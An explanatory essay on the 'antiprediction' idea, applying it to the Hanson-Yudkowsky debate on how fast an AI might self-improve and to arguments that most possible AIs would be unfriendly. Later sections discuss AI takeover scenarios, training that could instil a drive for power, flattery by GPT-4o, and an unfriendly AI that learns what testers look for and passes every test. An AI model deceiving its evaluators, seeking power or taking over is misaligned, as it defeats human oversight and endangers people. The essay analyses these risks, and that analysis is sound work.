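# Antipredictions about AI: when a confident claim needs little evidence

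## What an antiprediction is

An antiprediction is a claim that sounds startling but is close to what one would believe from ignorance alone, because it only denies a narrow possibility. The standard example is "You won't win the lottery." Somebody can tell a hopeful ticket-holder this without inside information about the draw, since the ticket covers one combination of numbers among millions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), set out the idea in December 2008 during a long argument about the future of AI.

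That argument took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky's main opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts, Hanson summarizes the claim he opposed, that within about a week a single AI might grow from insignificance to being able to take over the world. Hanson thought this was far beyond what growth economists or most AI researchers would estimate, and he wanted forecasts to use concepts already tested on data. Yudkowsky replied that he would gladly use the record of a hundred planets in our situation if he had it. Without one, he needed other ways to keep his speculation in check, and the antiprediction was one of those he proposed.

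### The lottery

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls a news story about a new Australian lottery. A reporter asked a man what he thought his odds of winning were, and he answered "fifty-fifty" because either he would win or he wouldn't.

The man was applying a respectable rule to the wrong list of cases. Gilboa (2013), in *The Principle of Indifference*, states the rule this way: if there are *n* possible outcomes and no reason to think one likelier than another, each gets a probability of 1/*n*. The answer then depends on the partition, which is the way one divides whatever might happen into cases that exclude each other and together cover everything. Take a draw of six balls from 49. With the partition "win / not win", *n* is 2 and the chance of winning comes out at 1/2. With one case for each combination of balls,

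*n* = (49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 13,983,816,

and the chance of winning is one in 13,983,816. One could also divide the outcomes by how many of the ticket's six numbers come up. That makes seven cases, from none to six, and indifference among them would give the jackpot a chance of one in seven.

All of these are proper partitions. Everyone who understands lotteries accepts the one with nearly fourteen million cases because of how the numbers are drawn. The organisers use balls of the same size and weight and mix them thoroughly, so swapping the numbers on any two balls would not change the odds. The seven cases, from matching no numbers to matching all six, have no such symmetry. About 44% of tickets match none, and almost no tickets match six. Gilboa accordingly calls the principle "quite appropriate for games of chance". The lottery antiprediction therefore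 relies on a good deal of knowledge about how lotteries work, even though we don't know which numbers will be drawn.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used this reasoning in 1814. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* quotes his observation that when several events are equally possible, any one of them "chosen at will" will probably not occur, since many cases exclude it and only one favours it. Laplace had to assume that the cases were equally possible, and critics have long objected that this is just another way of calling them equally probable.

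### Maximum entropy and measure

Yudkowsky's own definition is more technical. An antiprediction, he writes, is not far from a maximum-entropy prior, where a "prior" is the set of probabilities one starts from before further evidence comes in. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the formula for entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of case *i* and the sum runs over all the cases. *H* is zero when one case has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, from all the distributions that fit what one knows, the one with the largest *H*. If one knows nothing beyond the list of *n* cases, the winner is 1/*n* for each, so the principle of indifference drops out as a special case.

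The formula also explains why an antiprediction sounds so bold. With logarithms to base 2, which give entropy in bits, treating all lottery combinations as equally likely gives an entropy of about 23.7 bits, the highest possible. The man in the street puts half his probability on one combination and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, which gives about 12.9 bits, so he is claiming to know a great deal about which balls will be drawn. But if the only outcomes are "win" and "not win", his belief has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, while the belief that he will almost certainly lose has an entropy close to zero. A listener who considers only those two outcomes will hear "you won't win" as dogmatism, and may well protest that nobody can prove it.

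Ignorance usually doesn't support such a definite claim. According to Jaynes, maximum entropy yields reliable predictions only when the resulting distribution has a sharp peak. In one of his examples, a physicist knows one average related to an impurity atom's position in a crystal and wants to estimate a related quantity between 0 and 1. The physicist can say only that it probably falls between 0.13 and 0.83. In the lottery, by contrast, more than 99.99999% of the probability is on losing.

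When a quantity varies continuously, there are no separate outcomes to count, so we need a measure, a rule for how much weight each region of the possibilities gets. Jaynes concedes that maximum entropy alone doesn't settle which measure to use, because the answer changes with the parameter used to describe the problem. The LessWrong wiki, kept by the online community around Yudkowsky's writings, gives the example of a process about whose speed we know almost nothing, on a logarithmic scale from nanoseconds to centuries. Suppose the scale stops at one century. Equal weight for each factor of ten gives "one to three years" a probability of about 2.6%, and equal weight for each year gives it 2%, so on either measure it is safe to deny that the process will take one to three years. But the first measure gives "less than a year" a probability of 89% and the second gives it 1%, so any claim about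 whether the process will take less than one year or more than three depends on the measure.

In *davidad's shortform*, the researcher davidad concludes that maximum entropy is a sensible rule for minimum confidence only to the extent that the underlying measure is a sensible prior. A bad prior can even prevent learning. In *Inductive prior*, Yudkowsky describes someone who treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally probable, and so still gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads after thirty heads in a row.

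### Aliens

Yudkowsky thinks people fall for the wrong partition because the narrowness of human experience distorts their sense of how large the various possibilities are. They focus so much on one small region that it seems to fill half the space.

Experiments give some support to the idea that framing can do this. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of experiments from 2003, this time with 603 Americans. Some participants considered whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two cases. Others considered whether the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Asked for the chance that Sunday would not be the hottest, the first group gave a median answer of 72% and the second 85%. Treating the suggested cases as equally likely would give 50% and 86%. The wording changed people's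 answers, though even the first group ended up closer to the seven-day answer than to fifty-fifty. The effects were mostly weaker than in 2003, and they disappeared for a question about share prices and for a choice between a sure $10 and a bet.

Yudkowsky's next example is television aliens, which often have two arms, two legs, an upright walk and five fingers on each hand, partly because human actors play them. Such bodies are a tiny fraction of all the bodies that might work, and the claim "they won't look like humans" rules out only that fraction.

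He then does the same for minds: "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor." This sounds like a very specific forecast to humans, who tend to assume that minds have humour by default. Yudkowsky means only that an alien mind will be a point in mind design space, the imagined set of all possible minds, and that the point will lie outside "the narrow hyperplane that contains humor". A hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like an infinitely thin sheet of paper in a room, so its volume is zero. Nobody has counted how many possible minds have humour, so anyone who accepts this image has accepted the conclusion without that evidence.

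Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, objected to this example in the comments. He argued that useful traits tend to arise repeatedly, and that if there are common traits, humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for example, makes verse easier to remember for any creature in which one word brings similar-sounding words to mind, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another reader replied that evolution could surely find other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a solitary species would have no use for humour. A third doubted the whole picture, because one can label the axes of a space "humorous" or "conceptual" without learning which combinations any arrangement of atoms could produce.

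Shulman's point seems right, though limited. A lottery machine is designed to be fair, but any aliens would be products of evolution, which may produce similar results many times. The claim about bodies still holds up better than the one about humour, because it denies only that aliens would have a long list of human features together. Eyes and limbs could evolve often while five fingers, an upright walk and a human face almost never evolved together.

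Yudkowsky also applies the idea to AI in the post, arguing that an AI that FOOMs will probably take either less than a week or more than a century to do so. He calls this version "pretty naive" and offers it mainly to show how startling a claim can sound even when it rests on almost no knowledge.

### The other tools in the post

The antiprediction is one of several habits Yudkowsky uses to think about a future for which there is no data. He tries to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited rather than what will happen, and he expects few outcomes to be forced. He also likes arguments joined by "or". He borrows the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that a claim with several ways to be true is more probable than a story that needs every part to be true. Dawes noted that lawyers nevertheless avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money or out of jealousy or over a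 blocked promotion, because it sounds weak. Suppose three independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being sound. The conclusion has a probability of about 66% if any one of them is enough, but under 3% if it needs all three.

Yudkowsky checks that an argument does not depend on every detail by trying to compress it until it would fit on a T-shirt. In one slogan, he asks what happens to the steady doubling of computing power once computers do the research. In another, he infers from our similarity to chimps that small changes in brain design bring large gains in power. In a third, he asks us to imagine an AI with a thousand times more hardware, given that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimps. He would not find a slogan convincing on its own, but he uses it after the detailed work to show that the core idea holds without the details. He calls the three slogans "to some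 extent" disjunctive. The qualification is fair, since two of them rely on the same comparison with chimps and could fail together. One commenter challenged that comparison by pointing out that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours.

Yudkowsky ends with three tests of how strong a prediction is. First, he asks himself what he thinks he knows and why he thinks he knows it. Second, he asks how worried he feels about having to write an excuse if the prediction fails. Third, he imagines Nature replying "So what?" to his clever analysis and asks how indignant he would be. He asks whether it would be like reading that Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares or, a little less strongly, that banks were charging negative interest on loans. A commenter replied that negative interest had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to a *New York Times* markets story from that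 same week. The example shows a weakness of the second and third tests, which measure how firmly a person believes something rather than the grounds for the belief.

Yudkowsky says this leaves him only "slightly less nervous" about leaving tested concepts behind. He is more confident that one should not trust generalisations drawn from human experience alone. The first commenter complained that the post opens by recommending several possibilities but returns to a single prediction.

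### Two definitions and a neighbouring error

The meaning of "antiprediction" has changed. Early versions of LessWrong's wiki page *Antiprediction*, which Vladimir_Nesov created, defined it as a statement of confidence that an event will not happen. Such a statement was meant to stop people from clinging to the last chance of the event, so they could plan as if it were out of the question. A later draft added near-maximum entropy as an alternative definition. By September 2020, the page had dropped the older definition and described an antiprediction only as a startling claim that lies close to a maximum-entropy prior.

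A claim can easily meet one definition but not the other. "It won't snow in Cairo this July" is an antiprediction under the early definition because it is a confident denial, but not under the later one, because the confidence comes from weather records. The later definition is better because it ties the word to a particular justification, which a critic can examine by asking where the prior came from.

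The same wiki page links the idea to an error that Yudkowsky named in *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009). In his example, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no clues, and a detective proposes that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. Singling Mortimer out is a mistake even if the detective hasn't accused him, because most of the evidence needed against him goes into picking him from the crowd. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a billion boxes, one of which holds a diamond. It takes about 27 bits of evidence to narrow the boxes to ten, and only about 4 more to have better than even odds of choosing the right one.

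Privileging a hypothesis is thus a mistake in how people direct their attention, and an antiprediction is a claim about the world that can correct it. Both apply only when there are many similarly plausible alternatives. If an informant has named Mortimer, the detective does nothing wrong by focusing on him, and "Mortimer didn't do it" is no longer a safe claim.

Yudkowsky never applies the idea to what an AI would want in the 2008 post. Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, comes up only in the comments. A reader called Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to friendliness and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky bet against this, taking $10 from Unknown and promising to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if it came true. Two days after the post, he wrote that an unfriendly AI is the default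 result of FOOM, because researchers with shallow insights would build it and its values might drift as it rewrote itself. That argument is about how people would make the machine and doesn't involve counting possible minds.

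## The claim that AI would improve itself in under a week or over a century

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky questions the idea that a week is a natural unit for judging how fast an AI might improve. A week sounds short to humans, but it contains about 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals, each roughly the shortest duration to which present physics gives a clear meaning. Human neurons work at around 200 cycles a second, and he considers the timescale on which such creatures live no more special than the numbers on a lottery ticket.

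He then imagines an AI running on processors with a 2 GHz clock, which take two billion steps a second. If it FOOMs at all, he writes, it will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the region in between "isn't all that wide a target". So the FOOM will take less than a week or more than a century.

### The arithmetic

The conversion is correct, with some rounding. At two billion operations a second, 10¹⁵ operations take 5.8 days and 10¹⁹ take 158 years. The region between them covers four powers of ten, and whether four is a small number depends on how many there are altogether. From the Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) to the age of the universe (4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds) there are about 61. A logarithmic scale gives each power of ten the same weight, so the chance of a FOOM that takes between a week and a century is

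log₁₀(century / week) / log₁₀(age of universe / Planck time) = 3.72 / 60.9 ≈ 6.1%.

These figures change with the measure and with the two ends of the scale.

| Measure | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, Planck time to age of universe | 80.5% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Logarithmic, one tick of a 2 GHz clock to age of universe | 56.0% | 13.8% | 30.2% |
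| Logarithmic, one day to 1,000 years | 15.2% | 66.8% | 18.0% |
| Equal weight per second, zero to age of universe | 1 in 720 billion | 1 in 140 million | nearly all |

The second row starts the scale at one clock tick of Yudkowsky's 2 GHz processors, which is half a nanosecond. An AI running on them can't improve itself in less time than that, yet 34 of the original scale's 61 powers of ten lie below it, so more than half of the probability goes to FOOMs shorter than one tick. Removing these more than doubles the chance that a FOOM takes between a week and a century. That chance falls below 10% only on a scale of more than 37 powers of ten, and there are only 27 between one tick and the age of the universe.

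In the third row, self-improvement is assumed to take at least a day and at most a millennium, which puts two-thirds of the probability between a week and a century. In the last row, that window has a tiny probability, but "under a week" is extremely unlikely too. So "not between a week and a century" remains likely under more changes of measure than "under a week" does, though not under all of them.

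A defender of the wide logarithmic scale has two decent replies. First, ignorance about how long something takes should be equivalent to ignorance about how fast it goes. A logarithmic scale treats duration and speed alike, whereas equal weight per second favours enormously long FOOMs and equal weight per unit of speed favours enormously short ones. Second, starting the scale at one day already assumes what Yudkowsky is questioning, since a day is a unit of human life and the processors he describes run ten million times faster than neurons.

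I don't think these replies rescue the comparison with a lottery ticket.

Lottery organisers make the balls interchangeable, but nobody has done the same for the lengths of time an AI might take to improve itself. People build AIs, and any step that waits for a person, an experiment or a chip factory takes between hours and years. Human timescales are therefore special for an AI, at least early on. A maximum-entropy prior is supposed to include what one already knows, so Yudkowsky's description, "pretty naive", was fair.

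### From "not in between" to "under a week"

Yudkowsky adds that a faster AI will overtake any that needs more than a century to improve itself. That leaves only "under a week", which is no longer an antiprediction. A reader discussing the post in 2012 objected that ignorance might support "less than a week or more than a century", but that choosing "less than a week" takes further evidence.

The overtaking argument is reasonable, but it depends on the empirical assumptions that there are several AIs, that they differ in speed, and that the slow ones cannot stop the fast ones. Suppose each AI has a 15.2% chance of finishing within a week, as in the third row of the table. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one does so is about 81%. But AIs built in the same years would share chips and methods, so their speeds would not be independent. If their speeds were perfectly correlated,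 the chance would still be 15.2%. Starting dates also matter, because an AI that needs five years and starts today will finish before one that needs five days and starts in six years.

A commenter called Phil thought Yudkowsky was sliding from "possible" to "inevitable". Phil and others kept saying that outcomes other than FOOM were possible, and Yudkowsky kept replying that FOOM was possible, as if that answered them. Phil also suggested that progress to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace even if everything after it went much faster. The timescale argument doesn't address the first complaint, because it covers only an AI "that FOOMs at all". Someone who gives FOOM a 10% chance and accepts the widest scale should put the chance of a FOOM that takes less than a week at about 8%.

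Phil could not recall Hanson giving FOOM a probability above 5%. Someone, almost certainly Hanson since the remark was about his estimate, replied that "my <1% figure" was for a single AI suddenly FOOMing into something unfriendly that takes over the world, and that even a 1% risk is serious.

Two days after the original post, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky repeated that the range from a week to a century is "a narrow window", but conceded that his core argument did not need a one-week FOOM. One that took two years, or about 10¹⁷ sequential operations, would be enough. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁷ is exactly halfway between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹, the approximate operation counts for a week and a century. His core argument could therefore hold even if a FOOM fell in the middle of the range that the antiprediction rules out.

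But two years would make a practical difference. Hanson commented that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before. Another commenter asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's goals. Someone else thought a visible AI might survive by being useful, for example as the best search engine.

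### Hanson's case

Hanson responded to the Planck intervals in *What Core Argument?*, a post in his collection with Yudkowsky. He jokingly compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that evolution had probably left plenty of room for better mind designs, but he thought this gave no information about how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly.

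Hanson preferred to start from models that economists had tested on past growth. He measured an AI's power by its total capacity to do things, which is something like its economic product. Since there are roughly 10¹⁰ humans, an AI that could take over the world would have to be about 10¹⁰ times as capable as one person, and it would presumably start far below one person. He estimated the total growth at more than twenty powers of ten, or about sixty doublings. To fit them into a week, the AI would have to double its capacity about every three hours.

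Hanson objected that economies contain dozens of factors that develop together. Many of them speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially at a steady rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. A model with only two factors that feed each other can easily predict infinite growth, because it leaves out diminishing returns and everything else that slows the process. For a real FOOM, he argued, the loop would have to be much stronger than all of these.

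Hanson counted at most three occasions in human history when tools that improved one another had substantially changed the world's growth rate. He also described an attempt that fell short. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop in Engelbart's project was too weak to count, because the tools did not redesign the minds of the people using them.

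The same disagreement appears in the exchange under *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models treated AIs as black boxes similar to humans. Hanson replied that physicists also assume frictionless surfaces until they have a reason not to, and that economic models are so simple that one usually can't tell whether their agents are humans or AIs. He was willing to include AIs' ability to copy themselves, run at different speeds and trade parts of their minds. Yudkowsky said this still left out an AI's ability to expand its brain onto more hardware and redesign its own software. Hanson answered that economists have many models of product improvement, and that the debate had been about how easily one can improve the parts of a mind.

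Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a direct measurement of how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them could speed up the cognitive part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky also doubted that growth economists were the right judges, because all their professional experience was with humans. That is a fair reason to trust their models less, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

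Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on speed than the slogans suggest. Yudkowsky rejected the figure of twenty powers of ten in a week and expected "some number of years" of work before an AI reached the critical point. Hanson guessed that an economy with machine intelligence would take between a week and a month to double. Sixty doublings at that rate would take between 14 months and five years, a range that includes the two years in Yudkowsky's concession. The larger difference was that Hanson expected the whole economy to grow this way, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to outpace everyone else.

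### What has happened since

AI has gone from below human level to above it in several fields, and this has generally taken years. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that AI systems rival or surpass human experts in a growing number of domains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the Claude model of March 2024 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, and the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than human researchers at difficult points in their work. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

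All of this falls between a week and a century, the range that the antiprediction rules out. But people led most of the development, and a process led by people would run on human timescales whatever an AI could do alone. A better test would need to measure how much of the work AIs do and whether it goes faster as a result.

Anthropic began to publish such figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a human supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records, had Claude investigate how each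 kind of task was done, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation, so the estimate depends on AI assessments of AI work.

Even if AI does a large share of research work, the research may not get much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged its research in August to be significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI research and development had not sped up significantly from end to end. AI was automating some parts, but humans remained involved.

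The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can be reconciled, because Kavukcuoglu was describing AIs that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. Such help can matter a great deal to a lab without producing a FOOM. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

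Outsiders have trouble checking these accounts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

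AI doing the research is one possible cause of the sudden drop, but it could also be ordinary human progress arriving late, followed by a rapid increase in computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that one of its leaders described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, makes a similar case about Anthropic. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Both companies may have sped up when they adopted large-scale training for reasoning.

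Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

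Whether any of this counts against Yudkowsky depends on when a FOOM starts. If it started when AIs began to lead research, it has already lasted for months, so "under a week" is wrong and the antiprediction can come true only if the process takes more than a century. Yudkowsky could reply that a FOOM starts at the critical point, when an AI can sustain its own improvement, and that he always expected years of work before then. That reply is consistent with what he wrote in 2008, but it means that the years before the critical point can't be used to test his claim about what follows.

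Estimates of training time can still improve the prior. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ sequential operations at 2 GHz, which falls between a week and a century. As long as each new generation of AI needs a run like that, a single round of self-improvement takes longer than a week. An AI that found a much faster way to train, or could improve itself without a new run, would escape this limit. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

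## The claim that most possible AIs would be unfriendly

In August 2010, Yudkowsky extended the idea from how fast an AI might improve to what goals it would have. LessWrong readers were discussing whether to believe the Singularity Institute, the non-profit he had helped found. One of them called its claims "castles in the air" and complained that they rested on long chains of reasoning, in which every step has to be correct.

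Yudkowsky replied that his positive arguments were simple. He said his key predictions "generally turn out to be antipredictions", and that the long arguments only deal with objections and with priors that put too much probability on human-like minds. He reduced the case for unfriendly AI to the claims that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly and that most methods people intuitively think of for building a friendly one would fail.

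Only the statement about possible minds is an antiprediction. If friendly minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, someone who knows nothing else about AI can deny that a mind will be friendly. The statement about methods concerns what engineers can do, so it needs evidence. *IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong post on a later book by Yudkowsky, compares a randomly selected goal to shuffled metal parts, which are very unlikely to form a Boeing 747. But Boeing had a method for building 747s and built more than 1,500 of them.

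Suppose a method for making friendly AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise produces a random mind, which is friendly with probability *f*. The chance of a friendly AI is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

If *f* is one in a million, the result is 50% when *s* is 50% and one in a million when *s* is zero. The result depends almost entirely on *s*, so the statement about methods needs its own evidence.

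Max Harms offers some evidence. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) on alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals we want them to have. One common method rewards an AI for answers that human raters approve of. Harms argues that if slaveholders had used it, their AI would have learned to defend slavery, and he blames this kind of training for the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is a flaw in one method, but it doesn't show that most methods fail. Harms notes that Claude, which he calls probably the best-behaved model, relies less on human ratings and more on written principles. However, he asks how anyone would know that the principles are right.

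### A small target in a large space

In 2008, Yudkowsky described a map of mind design space on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Around the dot are enhanced minds that we would still recognise as people, then whatever those people might grow into, and then everything else. He suggested that two AIs might have less in common than a human and a petunia, which at least share molecular machinery that evolution has kept for two billion years. A reader objected that shared parts are weak evidence of similarity, since every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu.

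Yudkowsky concluded that one shouldn't generalise about all minds. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, a claim about every mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent machine would be kind, but it doesn't show that few would be, because the number of possible minds doesn't determine what proportion are friendly. If one in a million of those minds were friendly, there would still be about two to the power of a trillion minus 20 friendly ones.

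In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gives a reason to think few possible AIs would be friendly. He argues that human value has many parts, and that losing just one can sometimes make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks boredom, so it replays its single best experience until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

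Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of boredom does not mean every intelligent agent would have it, because an efficient agent explores only as much as exploring improves its results. With a hundred options and a million turns, it could try each option a hundred times, which takes 1% of its turns, and repeat the best one for the rest. Humans, however, want novelty for its own sake. One reader countered that an agent that has to do science or build spaceships must keep trying new things. That seems right as long as there is something left to learn, but these tasks give the agent no reason to continue afterwards.

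### A worked example

Yudkowsky doesn't estimate what fraction of minds are friendly. A simple model shows how a list of requirements could make it tiny. Suppose a friendly mind needs 20 features, each of which a mind either has or lacks, and half of all possible minds have any given feature. If the features are independent, the share of minds with all 20 is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. This number depends on independence, on the equal halves and on giving no credit to a mind with only some of the features.

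| Assumptions | Share of minds that qualify |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 10% of minds have each feature | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 90% of minds have each feature | 12% |
| Half have the first feature, and each later one is 90% likely given all the earlier ones | 6.8% |
| All 20 features always occur together | 50% |
| Any 18 of the 20 are enough | 1 in 4,970 |
| Any 15 of the 20 are enough | 2.1% |

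Some experimental evidence counts against independence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss it in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, one of the online answers accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that the result may make weak AIs more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that the AI's "goodness" direction, an internal pattern that goes with good behaviour, is true goodness. It might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths.

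That reply gives up much of the independence and relies instead on the assumption that there is no partial credit. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this assumption in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They argue that an AI that had all our values but gave them a low weight might still set something aside for us, whereas the world preferred by an AI with only some of our values may not contain flourishing people at all. This is persuasive for an AI powerful enough to bring about the world it likes best. A weaker AI would have to compromise with people, and having most of the features might then be enough. Yudkowsky also concedes in *Value is Fragile* that losing a single value would not always be fatal.

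### The burden of proof

If people expect AI to be friendly only because the minds they know are human, removing that assumption leaves them with the low starting probability. On Yudkowsky's view, the long arguments only remove the assumption, and anyone who still expects friendliness has to supply evidence for it. In the original model, moving from one in a million to even odds takes 20 bits of evidence, which means the evidence must be about a million times as likely if the AI is friendly as if it is not.

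Good behaviour may provide very little evidence that an AI is friendly. Suppose a friendly AI always passes a certain test, and an unfriendly one passes half the time because its makers trained it to. Each pass then gives one bit of evidence, and passing twenty independent tests would be enough to raise the odds of friendliness about a millionfold. But an unfriendly AI that has learned what testers look for will pass all of them, so the later results will add almost nothing.

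The amount of evidence needed also depends on the prior. If 90% of minds have each required feature, 12% have them all, and fewer than three bits of evidence are enough to reach even odds. Someone who starts at one in a million therefore also has to justify the assumptions behind that figure.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more precise version of the complaint about long chains by dividing the path to catastrophe into five stages. He gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut the AIs down, and 80% that the AIs can then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe.

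Harms objects that such lists tempt people to choose middling probabilities, overlook other routes to disaster and count the same evidence twice. For instance, the stages about training and better methods together give 91% confidence that one or the other works, although they share many of the reasons for optimism. This criticism of the estimate is fair. But neither Harms nor Bentham's Bulldog establishes much by counting possible minds, and they mainly disagree about whether particular methods will work.

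### Two early objections

Carl Shulman objected to the humour example in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* on the grounds that useful traits tend to recur across minds. The same objection applies to friendliness. Keeping promises helps any agent that needs partners, so the trait might be common even among very strange minds. A solitary mind would have no use for it, but Yudkowsky has a more general reply, which distinguishes instrumental values, held as a means to something else, from terminal values, held for their own sake. A mind that keeps promises because doing so is useful may stop once it no longer needs anyone.

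Humans do value some of these things for their own sake. Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, which clumsily turned useful habits into unconditional feelings. AI training might do the same, including with traits we don't want. Harms points out that an AI usually does worse at its training tasks if it loses time or computing power, so training could also instil a desire for power. Shulman's objection is a good reason to doubt that features are independent, but it doesn't show that the common features would be friendly.

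The other objection comes from a commenter in the 2010 thread, who told Yudkowsky that his claims were antipredictions only relative to "science-fiction notions of robots as metal men", and that most possible artificial minds are neither friendly nor unfriendly. The commenter allowed an exception if "mind" was defined so strictly that nobody then alive would see an artificial one.

Yudkowsky's definition of "unfriendly" includes indifference, so an AI can't be neither friendly nor unfriendly. This broad definition makes the claim easier to defend, but also weaker. A chess program counts as unfriendly because it doesn't care about humanity, yet it is harmless. "Most possible minds are unfriendly" implies "most possible minds are dangerous" only if the claim is restricted to capable AIs that pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky does something like this in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes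 about agents that choose whichever action best serves a fixed goal. The objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2010, because companies are deliberately building AIs that act on their own.

The remark about science fiction is stronger than it may seem. Someone who expects AI to resemble ordinary software has no human-centred prior to remove, so long arguments against such a prior won't change that person's expectations. This doesn't make the antiprediction false, since its truth doesn't depend on whether the listener ever believed in humanlike robots.

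### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued from the AIs that training might produce rather than from all possible minds. In an online answer accompanying their book, they explain why an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Their example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or instead about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a smarter AI with more control over its surroundings.

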